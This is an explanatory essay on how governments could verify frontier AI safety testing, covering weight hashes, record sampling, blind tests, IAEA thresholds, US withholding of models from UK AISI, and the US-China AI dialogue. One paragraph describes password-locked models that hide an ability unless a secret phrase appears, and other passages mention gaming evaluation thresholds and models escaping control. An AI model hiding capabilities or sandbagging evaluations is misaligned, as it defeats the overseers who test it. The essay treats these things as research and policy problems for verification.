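A developer can calculate a hash of a model's weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any of them changes. If the testers and a later inspector get the same hash, they have the same file. But an inspector can't tell by looking at a server which file it is running. Some recent chips, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell, offer a partial solution called confidential computing, which can give outsiders a signed statement of what software the chip has loaded. It works on a limited scale for computations that aren't very sensitive. A government would want much better protection before relying on it for weights that foreign spies are trying to steal.

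Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, suggests keeping tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Inspectors could rerun a random sample of the recorded requests on a sealed copy of the tested model. If the developer had secretly used another model for 1 percent of requests, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those requests (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>). The records would have to be complete, and inspectors would have to allow for small differences between the same model's answers on different chips.

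Cryptography could provide stronger evidence. Lawfare describes techniques that let one country run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine, without revealing the data. Dong argues that modern cryptography can already do this, which is true for modest computations, but proving every step of a frontier model's answers still appears far too slow for everyday use.

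A matching hash also doesn't cover the prompts, tools and safeguards around the model. Because an ordinary update changes the hash, the protocol would need a rule for how much a model can change before it needs new tests.

### Did the testers really try?

The testers' effort is the hardest of the four to verify. A proof can show that the agreed test ran on the agreed model, but not that it was a good test. A team that wants a low score can pass off poor testing as an attempt to save money. For now, the best checks are reading the records and having a foreign institute test the same model.

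Blind tests like those used in chemical weapons inspection could help. Laboratories that analyse samples for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) must regularly identify chemicals in test samples without knowing what the organisers added. In an AI equivalent, each institute would test a practice model whose ability another team had already established.

Researchers know how to make a practice model with a hidden ability. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained "password-locked" models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a secret phrase and otherwise imitate a weaker model. They found that training on a few good examples was often enough to bring the ability back. An institute that couldn't recover the hidden ability in a practice model would not be ready to test real ones. Passing would show its skill but not its honesty, since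 it could test the practice model thoroughly and deliberately do less with a model from its own country.

### Did the promised consequence follow?

If the consequence is a delayed release or extra safeguards, other governments can already check much of it with an ordinary customer account.

A pause in training inside a company is harder to confirm, because a power meter shows that a data centre is running but not whether it is training a model or answering customers. Inspectors, auditors and whistleblowers can help today, while hardware that reliably tells training from other work is still a research project. No known method can prove that a developer has deleted its last copy of a model, because it could keep a working copy on a hidden disk. An agreement would therefore be easier to verify if crossing a threshold triggered measures that leave evidence, such as safeguards that foreign testers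 can try to break.

### The nuclear inspectors' eight kilograms

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used a danger threshold for about half a century. Its "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. The threshold is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. The agency's advisers settled on these figures in the 1970s, drawing on a 1967 United Nations expert report. The figures allow for material lost in making a bomb.

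The number determines how hard inspectors look. For separated plutonium, which is nearly ready to use in a weapon, the agency has traditionally aimed to detect the loss of one significant quantity within about a month. For low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work, the goal has been a year. A country that secretly diverted 7 kilograms of plutonium to a weapon would still be breaking its agreement, even though that is less than one significant quantity.

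Critics have long thought the figures too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy has since disclosed that 4 kilograms is enough for a device. In the 1990s, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that skilled designers needed even less, and wanted the agency to cut its figures to about an eighth of their value. The agency has kept them, and defenders reply that they apply to an inexperienced country building its first bomb and that much lower figures would require far more inspection.

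Measurement error is also a problem. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure the flow to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Weighing alone can't show that nobody has taken enough for a bomb, so the agency adds cameras, seals and more frequent checks. The missing 1 percent of chips in the earlier example poses the same problem.

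The comparison between plutonium and AI models fails in several ways. Eight kilograms of plutonium weighs the same whoever measures it, while a model's score depends on the testers' skill. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. A model's abilities can also change when someone writes better software for it. Chips are more like plutonium because inspectors can count them, but the count only measures what a country could train.

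How the agency uses its number may apply to AI better than the number itself. Parties to an AI agreement could choose a rough threshold, explain why they chose it, and use it to decide how closely to inspect a model. They could still forbid hiding models below the threshold, which would reduce the benefit of staying just under it.

### Withholding models from an ally

Testers can't begin any of these checks until they have a model, and even close allies can't count on getting one. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to Mint, citing a September 2026 Politico report. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and described this as existing policy for every new frontier model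 from an American company.

A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government avoided criticising Washington and said its institute continued to work closely with the US government and both companies. OpenAI declined to comment. Anthropic did not comment either, but in its announcement of Mythos 5.1, quoted by the Greek news site Enikos, it said it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as soon as possible.

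UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

The American reason is sensible, because a government would want to repair its own systems before more people got hold of a powerful hacking tool. But every government could give the same reason for models developed on its territory. A common protocol could allow a fixed head start of, say, two weeks, but an open-ended head start would let the home country decide whether anyone else ever checked its results. Britain also can't tell whether its findings agree with the American verdict on a model, because the American threshold is classified.

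### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China don't have a close testing relationship to rely on. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists talks on AI safety among the main results of the two presidents' summit in Beijing in May 2026. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it.

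Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold another round of talks in November and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China calls them a dialogue on AI. The American announcement gave no starting date for the channel, and the Greek technology site InfoCom noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

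In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies disclose serious incidents to it. The two governments would then need a common threshold for when to alert each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Unlike a capability threshold, which is meant to apply before anything goes wrong, this one would apply afterward.

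Bessent came closer to the subject of common tests on 10 November, when he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods doesn't commit either country to use them. Gilad Abiri argued in an essay for the Chinese publication Caixin two weeks later that the next topic should be what developers must do before releasing a system.

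The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump told the regional summit there that he opposed "globalist regulation". Bessent announced the next day that the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

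United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published an account of it by early December. The presidents are due to meet again within days, for the fourth time this year. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) also reports slow progress on a separate memorandum on preventing military accidents, partly because American officials disagree about it. In the AI dialogue so far, the two governments have promised a channel and made plans to exchange testing methods, but have not publicly agreed on a shared test, threshold or means of verification.

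### Rivalry, and the temptation to stay under the line

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent described an American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

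Verification can also reveal secrets. A rival that sees detailed cyber test results learns how good the other country's hacking tools are, and perhaps which weaknesses they exploit. Scher and colleagues, who want much stricter controls than any government has proposed, acknowledge that verifying those controls could leak sensitive information.

A threshold also gives companies a reason to stop just short of it. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of powerful AI chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had much the same processing power but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. American officials rewrote the rule a year later.

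If a developer avoids the extra duties by making its model worse at designing pathogens, the capability threshold has worked as intended. But a developer could also lower the score without lowering the danger, for example by training the model to do badly on one kind of hacking puzzle. Governments that want their own companies to win might not look very hard for this. Secret tasks and several different tests make such manipulation harder, and duties that increase gradually make it less worthwhile.

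### What partial checks can do

Cooperation can still be useful even if governments can't verify everything. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests sharing limited information about emerging threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or deliberately escaping human control. Both governments have reason to worry about these dangers, whichever company's model causes them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the incident channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

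Some claims also need less checking than others. If country A announces that its own company's model has crossed a dangerous threshold, country B can usually take the warning seriously, because the announcement may embarrass A and lose it business. B has more reason to doubt an assurance from A that the model is safe. A protocol that begins with compulsory warnings therefore needs less verification than one that begins with permission to release.

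Governments can also combine several imperfect checks. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the blogger amodo recommends using technical tools together with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. If three independent checks each have a 40 percent chance of exposing an undeclared model, the chance that at least one will expose it is 78 percent (1 − 0.6<sup>3</sup>). That chance is lower if the same trick defeats all three. If each check also has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm, an innocent country will face at least one about 14 percent of the time, so the agreement needs a way to investigate alarms before anyone retaliates.

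A 78 percent chance of detection may be enough to deter a company that would lose its foreign customers if caught. It probably wouldn't persuade either superpower to stop training its best models in return for the other's promise to do the same. Both would want better evidence about internal use and the testers' effort than anyone can yet provide.

Rival governments have improved their evidence by taking measurements together. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they spent years arguing over whether seismic readings showed violations. In 1988, each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, and the treaty came into force two years later with stronger verification provisions. American and Chinese testers could similarly run the same tests on an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3, which the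 American and British institutes have already examined, and compare their scores and records. Neither side would have to hand over a secret model, and each would learn how far it could rely on the other's measurements.
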